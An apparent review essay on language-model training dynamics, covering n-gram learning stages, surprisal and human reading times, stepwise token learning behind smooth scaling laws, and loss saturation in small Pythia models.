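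Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found more direct evidence for 2-grams by looking inside the models. They searched for small sets of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone, with the other weights set to zero and the token embeddings kept. In models with up to a billion parameters, about 10 million weights were enough to reach a correlation above 0.95 with 2-gram surprisal, regardless of model size. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the complete model.

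These subnetworks matched 2-grams best at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model had begun to move away from 2-grams, and they were still present at the end of training. Searching for such subnetworks can partly create them, as Chang and Bergen found them even in untrained models, especially after adding trained embeddings, though the match was weaker. Removing the subnetworks from trained models badly damaged the models' predictions, which is more convincing evidence.

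The clearest demonstration for 3-grams uses an artificial language with five symbols. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) reports that a simplified two-layer transformer first learned to use only the previous symbol, and its loss stopped falling for a while. Then one of the two components that read earlier symbols shifted to the symbol two positions back, and the model began to predict from 3-grams. The mechanism changed at each stage, but this model is far simpler than Pythia.

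### Human reading times and rare words

People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use a model's surprisal to predict how long a reader will spend on each word. In earlier studies, better language models predicted reading times more accurately, but from around 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) traces the reversal to rare words.

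They used 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, with 70 million to 66 billion parameters, and four collections of English reading times:

| Collection | Readers | Text | Words | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 181 | 10 stories | 10,245 | Key presses |
| Dundee | 10 | 67 newspaper editorials | 51,501 | Eye tracking |
| GECO | 14 | A novel by Agatha Christie | 56,441 | Eye tracking |
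| Provo | 84 | 55 short passages | 2,746 | Eye tracking |

In the first collection, readers pressed a key to reveal each word. In the others, a camera tracked their eyes, and the reading time ran from the first look at a word until the eyes moved past it, including any looks back at earlier text. Oh and colleagues analyzed about half the data, which gave them between 52,960 and 384,905 reading times per collection.

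A separate regression for each language model predicted a word's reading time from its surprisal, length, frequency and position in the sentence, plus some eye-movement measures where available. On all four collections, the regressions generally had larger errors when the surprisals came from larger models. This effect of model size was strongest in the rarest fifth of the words.

The larger models gave these words much lower surprisal, so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. For example, if each bit of surprisal adds 3 milliseconds, and a small model gives "cassowary" 15 bits while a large one gives it 8, the predicted time falls by 21 milliseconds, though the actual reading time is the same. On more common words, the regressions based on larger models tended to predict times that were too long. Oh and colleagues attribute this to how the regressions are fitted: larger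 models have lower surprisals overall, so the regression gives each bit more weight to match the same reading times.

They also followed eight Pythia models through nine checkpoints. Until step 1,000, models of all sizes had similar surprisals, and learning to predict rarer words improved the fit to reading times. From step 2,000, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones, and their fit to reading times worsened faster. This agrees with *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, in which Oh and Schuler (2023) found the best fit after about 2 billion training tokens.

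To find out how larger models predict rare words, Oh and colleagues limited the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. This worsened the larger models' predictions more than the smaller models', so the larger models had relied more on distant text. But they still predicted better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned more about words that occur close together. Since the n-gram study excluded most names and many rare words, it probably understates how much large and small models differ on ordinary text.

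Oh and colleagues conclude that large models learn "superhumanly complex associations" for rare words, but reading times alone can't establish this. A rare word may take longer to recognize even when the reader expected it, and the regression's single linear term for frequency might not capture the whole delay. The researchers acknowledge that frequency may have an effect separate from predictability.

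### Leaked texts, n-grams and memory

Another possible explanation was that the larger models had memorized the test passages, many of which are available online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found few long overlaps between five reading collections and the training data. They then trained models with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five collections, so leaked test passages aren't needed to produce the effect. They can exaggerate it, though, since the effect of size became stronger when the models were deliberately trained on the test passages.

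Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, connect the reversal to the n-gram stages. They propose that reading times on ordinary text mostly reflect short word sequences, so a model fits them best when its predictions resemble those of 2- and 3-gram models. This would explain why the best fit in Pythia comes around step 1,000. They base their argument partly on timing, since readers usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, while the brain response linked to accessing a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. Readers therefore often move on before they have fully worked out the preceding text.

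They tested this on Provo and GECO with Pythia, the GPT-2 copies and a third family called Gemstone. For each checkpoint, they measured how closely its surprisals matched 2-grams and how closely they matched the time readers first spent on a word. The two measures had a correlation of 0.97 or higher for every model family in both collections. Measures that rise and fall together during training can easily correlate this strongly, whatever the cause.

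The n-gram counts are better evidence because they involve no training curve. On Provo, unigrams and 2-grams generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and each longer n-gram did worse. But Michaelov and Levy used simple correlations without controlling for word length, and common words tend to be short and quick to read. The best neural checkpoints also did slightly better than the raw counts, perhaps because readers respond to something that 2-grams miss or because the neural models estimate rare sequences better.

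Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, consider n-gram models too limited to represent human prediction, since readers are sensitive to much longer contexts. They attribute LLMs' superhuman prediction to memory. An English-speaking child has typically heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained up to 15 trillion. Models also retain earlier parts of a text much better than people do. In experiments with repeated passages, models gave words in the second occurrence probabilities close to 1, while people predicted them less accurately.

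The two accounts are compatible to some extent. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people use only n-grams, and they cite work in which more powerful models better predict other signs of language processing, such as the N400, the brain response mentioned above. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the opposite for brain scans. Reading also involves more than prediction. Timkey and colleagues (2026) found that next-word probabilities explain the early stages of reading a word but not the looks back and rereading that follow when the word is hard to fit into the sentence. The eye-tracking times in the 2024 analysis include such looks back, so surprisal from a language model of any size may be unable to explain some of their variation.

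## How abrupt token learning adds up to a smooth loss curve

A language model's average loss falls along a smooth power law, but its loss on a single token often falls in one short drop. The average can still be smooth if different tokens drop at different times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, a preprint that Wang, Yang and colleagues released in June 2026, argues that the spread of these times determines the shape of the average curve. Their decomposition of the curve into single-token drops reproduces the average well. They have weaker evidence that the model learns most tokens in a single step, and other researchers derive the power law without assuming that it does.

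### Three possible sources of the power law

Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, consider three explanations:

- The power law comes from the training process as a whole, for instance from the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or noise.
- The loss on each token falls as a power law, and the average has the same shape.
- The model learns different tokens at different points in training, and the average reflects how these points are spread out.

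They favor the third explanation. They argue against the training process as the cause by pointing out that drops happen at similar times across random seeds. This rules out random noise, but not a cause that all the runs share, such as the loss function. They argue against power laws for single tokens by showing example curves that stay flat, drop, then flatten again.

### From single drops to an average

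To locate each token's drop, Wang and colleagues fit its loss with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

ℓ(a) = ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the position on the horizontal axis, such as the training step, and ℓ_post is the loss after the drop. Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its sharpness. The learning time τ is the point where half of the drop has happened. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ, or about 2,200 steps when λ is 2 per thousand steps.

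The rate at which the token's loss falls is the slope of this curve with the sign reversed:

Δ × λ × σ(λ(a − τ)) × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

This is a bell-shaped pulse that peaks at τ with a height of Δλ/4, and the area under it is Δ. A token contributes almost nothing to the improvement of the average well before or well after its learning time.

The table shows four invented tokens. Each token's loss drops from 5 nats to 1 with a sharpness of 2 per thousand steps, and only the learning times differ.

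| Loss after | 0 steps | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token with τ = 2,000 | 4.93 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token with τ = 4,000 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token with τ = 8,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token with τ = 16,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 4.98 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The average falls by about 1 nat from each column to the next, but this takes 3,000 steps at first and 8,000 at the end. Improvement slows down because the learning times get further apart, even though every drop is equally sharp. With only four tokens, the full curve would look like a staircase and be almost flat around step 12,000, but with a million tokens the drops overlap and the curve looks smooth.

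For many tokens, Wang and colleagues replace the individual pulses with a single shared one. They shift every pulse so that its peak is at zero and average them to get g. They also record p(τ), the distribution of learning times, which they call the learning-time spectrum. The rate at which the average loss falls is then approximately

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

This operation, called a convolution, adds up copies of g, one placed at each learning time. If g is narrow compared with the distances over which p changes, the result is a slightly blurred p. The shape of the loss curve then depends on how many tokens are being learned at each point and hardly at all on the exact form of a single drop.

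The average loss follows a power law if the learning times do. If p(τ) falls as τ^−(1+α), the share of tokens still unlearned at step a falls as a^−α, and so does the part of the loss that training can still remove. With α = 0.5, if 40% of tokens are unlearned at step 10,000, 20% will be at step 40,000 and 10% at step 160,000.

### Training steps, data and model size

Wang and colleagues tested the decomposition on three horizontal axes. They used a private training corpus of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code, with validation text from the same mixture.

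| What varies | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs | A100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 1, plus 2 for comparing seeds | 133 |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 | 358 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion each | 60 | 422 |

The 290-million-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The learning rate never decayed during the long training run, so decay cannot have caused any late drops. For the other two axes, data and model size, the researchers tuned the settings and took the lowest loss they could reach at each value.

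The average loss followed a power law on all three axes, though for training steps it did so only after an initial phase. Most learning times were early, with a long tail of late ones. The rate of improvement reconstructed from p and g closely matched the actual rate.

The meaning of "learning time," τ, depends on the horizontal axis. When the axis shows the amount of training data, each point on a token's curve comes from a separate, finished run, and τ is the amount of training text at which the final loss has fallen halfway. When the axis shows model size, τ is a threshold size. Wang and colleagues measure it in arithmetic operations per token, because the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model includes weights that are idle for any given token. If a token's threshold is 2 billion operations per token, for example, models well below that size still predict it badly after 10 billion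 training tokens, while models well above it predict it about as well as the largest ones. The threshold would probably be lower if every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so it is not a fixed minimum size for learning the token.

The order in which tokens are learned agrees with the earlier studies of word frequency and n-grams. In the long training run, rare tokens and tokens that need a long context were learned later on average. Wang and colleagues measured how much context a token needs as the shortest context that gives 90% of full-context performance. The trend continued beyond 256 tokens, twice the longest context in the five-run study. Tokens in books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest, followed by those in mathematics and factual text, and then those in reasoning problems, question-answer text and code.

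### How well the sigmoid fits

The average of the fitted curves nearly matches the average of the actual losses, but this is weak evidence that the fits are accurate for single tokens. If each fit were off by 0.5 nats at each checkpoint, in random directions, the average over a million tokens would be off by only about 0.0005 nats. The learning times also come from the same curves whose average they are used to reconstruct, so the match is a consistency check, not a prediction.

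Wang and colleagues measure the quality of the reconstruction on real text only in much smaller models. They trained a 19-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with four combinations of training data and tokenizer, and the reconstruction explained between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variation in the rate of improvement. This shows that the method isn't limited to one corpus or to mixture-of-experts models, but the result is again about the average. For the three main experiments, the paper reports neither a comparable figure nor how well the sigmoids fit single tokens. The appendix shows fifty raw curves from the long run, but the researchers picked tokens with a strong signal.

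A sigmoid fit also returns a learning time for any curve, whether or not it contains a step. If a token's loss declines slowly throughout training, the fit puts τ somewhere in the middle and makes λ low. If the loss only fluctuates, the fit may pick out a chance dip. Aligning many such curves at their fitted learning times would then produce an average drop, much as choosing tokens that rise in one OPT model guarantees an average rise in that model. The agreement between seeds is good evidence that the drops are not artifacts of this kind, but only for the few tokens shown.

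All pulses calculated from fitted sigmoids have the same bell shape and differ only in height and width, so their similarity doesn't show that the model learns tokens in similar ways. Wang and colleagues compared the average pulses for seven kinds of text and found them almost identical after adjusting for height. This supports using a shared pulse to reconstruct the average, but the average pulse for code can look like the one for web pages even if individual tokens vary widely within both.

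Wang and colleagues let Δ be negative, so a sigmoid can fit a token whose loss rises during training, but it cannot fit one whose loss rises and then falls. Chang and colleagues found sudden, reproducible changes in both directions.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a separate study of OLMo 2 models, reached a different conclusion about single tokens. It describes their curves as varied and often noisy, with "no obvious shared parametric form". Power laws, which Wang and colleagues had rejected as a description of single tokens, approximated a substantial fraction of the curves well. Both studies find that averaging over many different tokens produces the smooth curve. With few or noisy checkpoints, a sigmoid and a power law can fit the same token about equally well. Wang and colleagues released a million curves with their fitting code, so others can compare the two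 fits on them even though the training corpus is private.

### Is this compatible with steady change in OPT?

Xia and colleagues reported that they "did not discover any phase change" in the OPT models, and that everything they measured changed steadily. This mostly doesn't conflict with abrupt token learning, because they examined averages over groups of tokens, whole texts or many test questions. Such averages change steadily as long as the learning times within a group are spread out. An average would show a phase change only if the loss on many tokens dropped at about the same time. That might happen very early in training, before the first checkpoints of the largest OPT models.

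Their results for single tokens are harder to compare. Many of the tokens that fitted none of Xia and colleagues' categories had large swings, which a single drop doesn't explain. But some may have dropped early and then fluctuated by more than the 5% that the "stagnated" category allows. The tokens whose perplexity rose and later fell are a clearer exception to the one-step description.

### Changing the training text

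If learning times are informative, developers should be able to speed up training by choosing text that the model is about to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this with 290-million-parameter models. They trained a reference model and estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They continued training from the reference model's checkpoint at step 2,000, using more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

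In a second test, they trained a model from scratch on 5 billion tokens. After the first 1,000 steps, they repeatedly shifted the training mixture towards passages with the largest predicted fall in loss. From then on, the model needed roughly 11% fewer steps to reach the same validation loss. This result supports choosing text by how much the model can still learn from it, but it doesn't depend on tokens being learned abruptly, because the predictions came from power laws fitted to the loss on whole passages.

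The paper gives no error bars for either speedup. According to the refitted loss formula, a speedup of 1.12 at 5 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.024 nats. Two runs that differ only in seed would typically differ by 0.011 nats, given the standard deviation of 0.008 mentioned earlier for models of about this size. The gain is about twice that difference, though both estimates come from other corpora. Repeating the runs with a few seeds would show how reliable the gain is.

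Unlike in the curve fitting, the researchers in these experiments changed the training text and observed the effect. The results show that estimated learning times help identify useful text, but not that the learning times cause the power law, since many other ways of selecting text might also speed up training. A direct test would change the distribution of learning times and check whether the loss curve changes shape as predicted.

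Wang and colleagues come closest to this with artificial arithmetic problems that combined additions, subtractions and multiplications. They controlled the difficulty by varying the length of the problems from 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the model learned the short problems first, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line rather than as a power law. They then made longer problems rarer, with frequency proportional to 1/length². The decomposition still matched the loss curve, but they do not report that the curve had become a power law, so the test is incomplete.

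The arithmetic problems also helped explain the speedups. The researchers resumed training from three checkpoints, each time moving 10 percentage points of the mixture from problems the model had learned early to problems it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain at the latest checkpoint. Learning times moved earlier, but the drops were no sharper, since the peaks of the pulses stayed about the same. The speedups on real text were much smaller, perhaps because one passage contains tokens with many different learning times.

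### Skills learned one at a time

The idea that a smooth curve can hide many abrupt changes is older than this decomposition. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, that each quantum is either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently useful ones first.

They derive the power law by supposing that the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned the first n quanta, the rest add up to a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, so this loss falls as N^−α. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the number of quanta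 learned after S steps grows as S^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)).

The quanta model therefore predicts a smaller exponent for training steps than for parameters. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, but they measured 0.28. The gap is larger in the 2024 refit, where the predicted data exponent is 0.26 and the fitted one is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It suggests an alternative in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal, which seems closer to published results.

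Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* takes its sigmoid from a later paper on the same kind of task, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), in which a simple model produces S-shaped learning curves for individual skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quanta model's data scaling law to groups of tasks with different average losses.

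The pattern was less clear in real text than in the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", for example, a model might first learn to predict a place name, then an Australian city, and finally Canberra.

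This differs from Wang and colleagues' account, in which a model learns a token once it has acquired the last regularity needed to predict it. The token's loss would then drop once, whereas several quanta acting separately would cause several drops. With one run per model size, it is hard to tell which account is right. Michaud and colleagues warn that noise could produce what looks like a sudden drop, and suggest training with several seeds at each size. They also acknowledge that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many separate skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

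### Deriving the exponent from the text itself

A power law doesn't require abrupt learning. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of the training text to predict how quickly loss falls with more data.

One property is how strongly tokens are correlated with the tokens n positions before them, which falls roughly as n^−β. A model can use such a correlation only if it stands out from chance variation. In a training set of P tokens, chance variation shrinks as 1/√P, so the longest distance at which the model can use correlations grows as P^(1/(2β)). The other property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its minimum as n^−γ. Putting the two together, the reducible loss falls as

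P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Doubling the usable distance then takes about 3.4 times as much text, and the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions were consistent, within measurement uncertainty, with the losses of models trained on different amounts of text.

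Wang and colleagues' reconstruction uses learning times taken from the curve it explains, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit either exponent to the final curve. They did estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. Several architectures gave consistent results, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within the usable distance, which their experiments support for distances of up to 12 tokens.

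The theory was tested only at a small scale, where the usable distance reached a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of more than 100,000, so the same mechanism may not set their exponents.

The two accounts fit together in one respect, since tokens that need longer contexts are also learned later. Combining them gives a prediction that neither gives alone. If the usable context determines when a token's loss drops, the number of tokens learned at each amount of data should fall as a power law with exponent −(1 + γ/(2β)), which is about −1.19 on TinyStories. Researchers could check this by fitting learning times to models trained on different amounts of that text.

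### A power law from the loss function

The statistics of the text may not be the whole explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) that found power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, data with no explicit power-law structure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the slow improvement during training to the loss function and to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct prediction puts nearly all the probability on one token, the loss and the weight updates both shrink as the model approaches it. They find that the loss then falls as training time to the power of −1/3, so halving the remaining loss takes eight times as long. Their paper, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, reports support for this from toy models and language models.

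The softmax account is an explanation from the training process, the first of the three possibilities that Wang and colleagues consider, and it would work the same way with every random seed. It also predicts that a token's loss keeps falling slowly long after its main drop, whereas a sigmoid levels off exponentially, leaving almost nothing to gain soon after the drop. Single tokens are probably too noisy to show the difference, but averaging the raw losses of many tokens aligned at their learning times could reveal it.

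## Why some small Pythia models got worse late in training

Average loss normally falls throughout training, even while the loss on some tokens rises. In the smallest Pythia models, however, the average fell, then rose, and never fully recovered. Researchers call this saturation. The main proposed explanation is that these models' output layers were too narrow to make all the predictions that text requires. A narrow output layer does raise the loss, but that alone doesn't explain why the loss rose late in training. A nearly identical model trained in 2026 did not get worse.

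### How much worse the models got

Pythia's developers noticed in 2023 that their smaller models got worse at a test called LAMBADA near the end of training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens drawn at random from the Pile, the models' training corpus. In models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose.

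The table compares the lowest-loss checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model with its final one.

| Test | Lowest-loss checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| WikiText, perplexity | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze, accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

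In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The increase in perplexity corresponds to 0.29 nats of loss, so the final model typically gave the right word about a quarter less probability than the earlier checkpoint had. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the increase was 0.09 nats. The final checkpoint was bound to look worse on the text that Godey and colleagues used to find the minimum, but it need not have done worse on these five other datasets.

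The loss began to rise after the first 7% of training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000 of 143,000, and was still falling at that point.

The decline recurred in repeated Pythia runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they tested except 410 million parameters, and fell most in the smallest models. Godey and colleagues saw loss rise at 410 million parameters, while other papers put the upper limit of the decline at 160 million. The loss and accuracy results at 410 million are compatible, because a small rise in loss need not change which answer a model rates most likely.

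Godey and colleagues estimated the shortfall by refitting the two size constants, A and α, in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, then extrapolating to the smaller models. On average, the smaller models' loss was 8% higher than predicted at the final checkpoint and about 4% higher at the lowest-loss checkpoint. The refitted formula predicts a final loss of about 3.08 for a 160-million-parameter model, so 8% would be roughly 0.25 nats.

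They kept the other constants from 2022, which were inaccurate, but this hardly matters. After 300 billion tokens, the parts of the formula that don't depend on model size add up to 1.94 with the 2022 constants and 1.95 with the corrected ones. Extrapolating from 410 million parameters down to 14 million adds more uncertainty. The fit also includes the 410-million-parameter model, which had also got worse, and this would raise the predictions for smaller models and make their shortfall look smaller than it was.

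### Flat, rising and unfinished curves

A small model's loss can stop improving even when training is going normally. In the loss formula, the loss levels off at a value set by the model's size but never rises. *EvoLM* (2025) calls this flattening "saturation" and found that it began at around 80 to 160 training tokens per parameter in models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. When Xia and colleagues wrote that small OPT models stop at a suboptimal distribution, they also meant that the models stopped improving, not that their overall loss rose.

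If the loss does rise, overfitting is probably not the cause. An overfitted model keeps improving on its training data, but Godey and colleagues measured the rise on text from Pythia's own training corpus, which the models had gone through only about once. The models that got worse were also the smallest, which have the least capacity to memorize. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) does report overfitting in transformers that predict sequences of numbers, but most clearly in the larger ones.

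The learning-rate schedule can't explain a late rise in loss either, because it distorts the loss less towards the end of a run. Pythia's learning rate was falling while the small models' loss rose, and the falling rate should have lowered the loss.

The learning rate schedule may make the damage look smaller than it was. At each model's lowest-loss checkpoint, the learning rate still had some way to fall, and lowering it from there would probably have reduced the loss further. For this reason, Godey and colleagues expected the loss at those checkpoints to be above the formula's prediction. If this explains the whole 4% gap, the models could have reached the predicted loss, and the later deterioration is responsible for the full 8%.

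### Why a narrow output layer limits predictions

At each position, a transformer's last layer produces a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The output layer stores another vector of d numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. To score an entry, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

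p(i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here wᵢ is the output vector of entry i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, but the width is 128 in the model with 14 million parameters, 768 in the one with 160 million and 1,024 in the one with 410 million. In the 160-million-parameter model, 768 numbers determine about 50,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

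The scores form a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each vocabulary entry. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. Because every score comes from d numbers, the rank is at most d.

A width of two shows what goes wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with output vectors pointing to the four points of the compass: "red" north, "blue" south, "cat" east and "dog" west. A word scores highest when h points towards it, and making h longer brings its probability as close to 1 as one likes. But the scores of "red" and "blue" always add up to zero, and so do those of "cat" and "dog". It follows that

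p(red) × p(blue) = p(cat) × p(dog)

After "She painted the door", the model can't give "red" and "blue" a probability of about one half each and the animal words almost none. Moving "red" next to "blue" would help in this context, but it would put two other words opposite each other. A third dimension would solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues described this limit in 2018 and called it the softmax bottleneck. How much it matters depends on the predictions that real text requires. To estimate this, Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each four-token sequence in film reviews, Wikipedia and the Pile. They put the resulting probabilities in a table and calculated how well a table of lower rank could approximate it. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 removed about half of the error, which became negligible only at a rank of 10,000 to 15,000.

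This probably overstates the problem, because the limit applies to the scores, not to the probabilities. If each of 50,000 contexts is always followed by a different token, the table of probabilities has rank 50,000, yet a model of width two could in principle fit it arbitrarily closely by spacing the tokens around a circle. Counts of four-token sequences contain many rows of this kind, since most such sequences are rare and have only one recorded continuation. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove more generally, in *Lost in Backpropagation*, that a model with a width of at least two can give the most likely next token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary.

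### Training output layers of limited rank

Godey and colleagues also tested the limit directly. They froze several Pythia models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama, so that the vectors these models produced could not change, and trained new output layers, each with a fixed maximum rank, on about 150 million tokens. Loss was noticeably worse when this maximum was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the frozen model.

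This is good evidence that a narrow output layer hurts performance even when the rest of the model is excellent. The threshold also roughly matches the widths of the Pythia models that got worse. But the width doesn't change during training, so although it can explain why the loss is too high, it can't explain why the loss rises. At their lowest-loss checkpoints, the small models had weights that did better within the same limit, so something must have moved them away from those weights.

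The output layers did change abruptly at about that time. Godey and colleagues tracked the layers' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions. In the small models these values became more and more even, until suddenly one was far larger than the rest. The vectors that the last layer produced for different contexts also began to point in nearly the same direction. Larger models showed neither change. At 410 million parameters, loss rose but the vectors didn't line up, so a rise in loss may not always come with this alignment.

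Later studies describe such a collapse using the effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of a matrix's singular values after they are scaled to add up to 1. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. If one value makes up 97% of the total and three others 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4. A model can therefore stop using most of its dimensions even though the number of dimensions stays the same.

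The inner layers changed too. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared each layer's activity at successive checkpoints with its activity at the end of training. After 20% of training, the average similarity was 0.7 to 0.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but around 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. The effective rank of the small models' inner layers also fell throughout training. Diehl Martinez and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. The low early similarity could even be a result of the collapse, because a drastic change late in training would make all the earlier checkpoints look unlike the last one.

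### A narrow layer can also slow learning

Godey and Artzi propose that the main problem with a narrow output layer is its effect on training. The error in the 50,000 probabilities has to pass back through the output layer before it can guide changes to the rest of the model, and only d directions get through. In five model families, including Pythia, they found that the output layer reduced the size of this error signal by 95 to 99%.

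To separate this effect from model size, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same layers and a width of 4,096, but the rank of the output layer varied from 32 to 4,096. Every increase in rank lowered the loss. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast.

They also built an artificial language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. A model of width 576 could in principle predict this language almost perfectly, but when they increased the vocabulary to 131,072 symbols, it failed to learn the rule at any learning rate they tried. So a model can be wide enough to represent a solution and still not learn it in training.

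This explanation fits the small Pythia models better than a limit on what they can express, because it concerns how models train. However, it doesn't yet explain why they got worse late in training. The eight models learned at different speeds and kept steady gaps between them, and Godey and Artzi don't describe any of them getting worse. The share of the signal lost in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also stayed nearly constant during training, and a constant problem is unlikely to cause a sudden change.

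### A matched model that did not get worse

Most of the evidence linking low rank to a late rise came from one model family. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 108 OLMo-style models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables. The researchers trained them on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile and varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

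None of these models got worse late in training. The most extreme run used 32,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, compared with about 3,500 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. So a very long run isn't enough to make a small model deteriorate.

For a closer comparison, they trained another model to match the 14-million-parameter Pythia model except for one difference in architecture. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In Pythia, the two parts work in parallel on the same input. In the matched model, they work in sequence, so the feed-forward part receives the result of the attention part. Near the end of training, Pythia's loss rose as the effective rank of its output layer dropped sharply, but neither change occurred in the matched model.

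Kulkarni and colleagues then trained this model on only 8 billion tokens, using small batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The run therefore took about 122,000 steps, compared with Pythia's 143,000. The effective rank of the model's output layer fell much lower, but the model's loss still didn't rise.

Across the 108 models, those with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Controlling for the training settings reduced the correlation to −0.13. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the effective rank, whether or not they improved the loss. The adjusted correlation may understate the relationship, though, because controlling for these settings also removes any harm that a small batch size does by lowering the effective rank.

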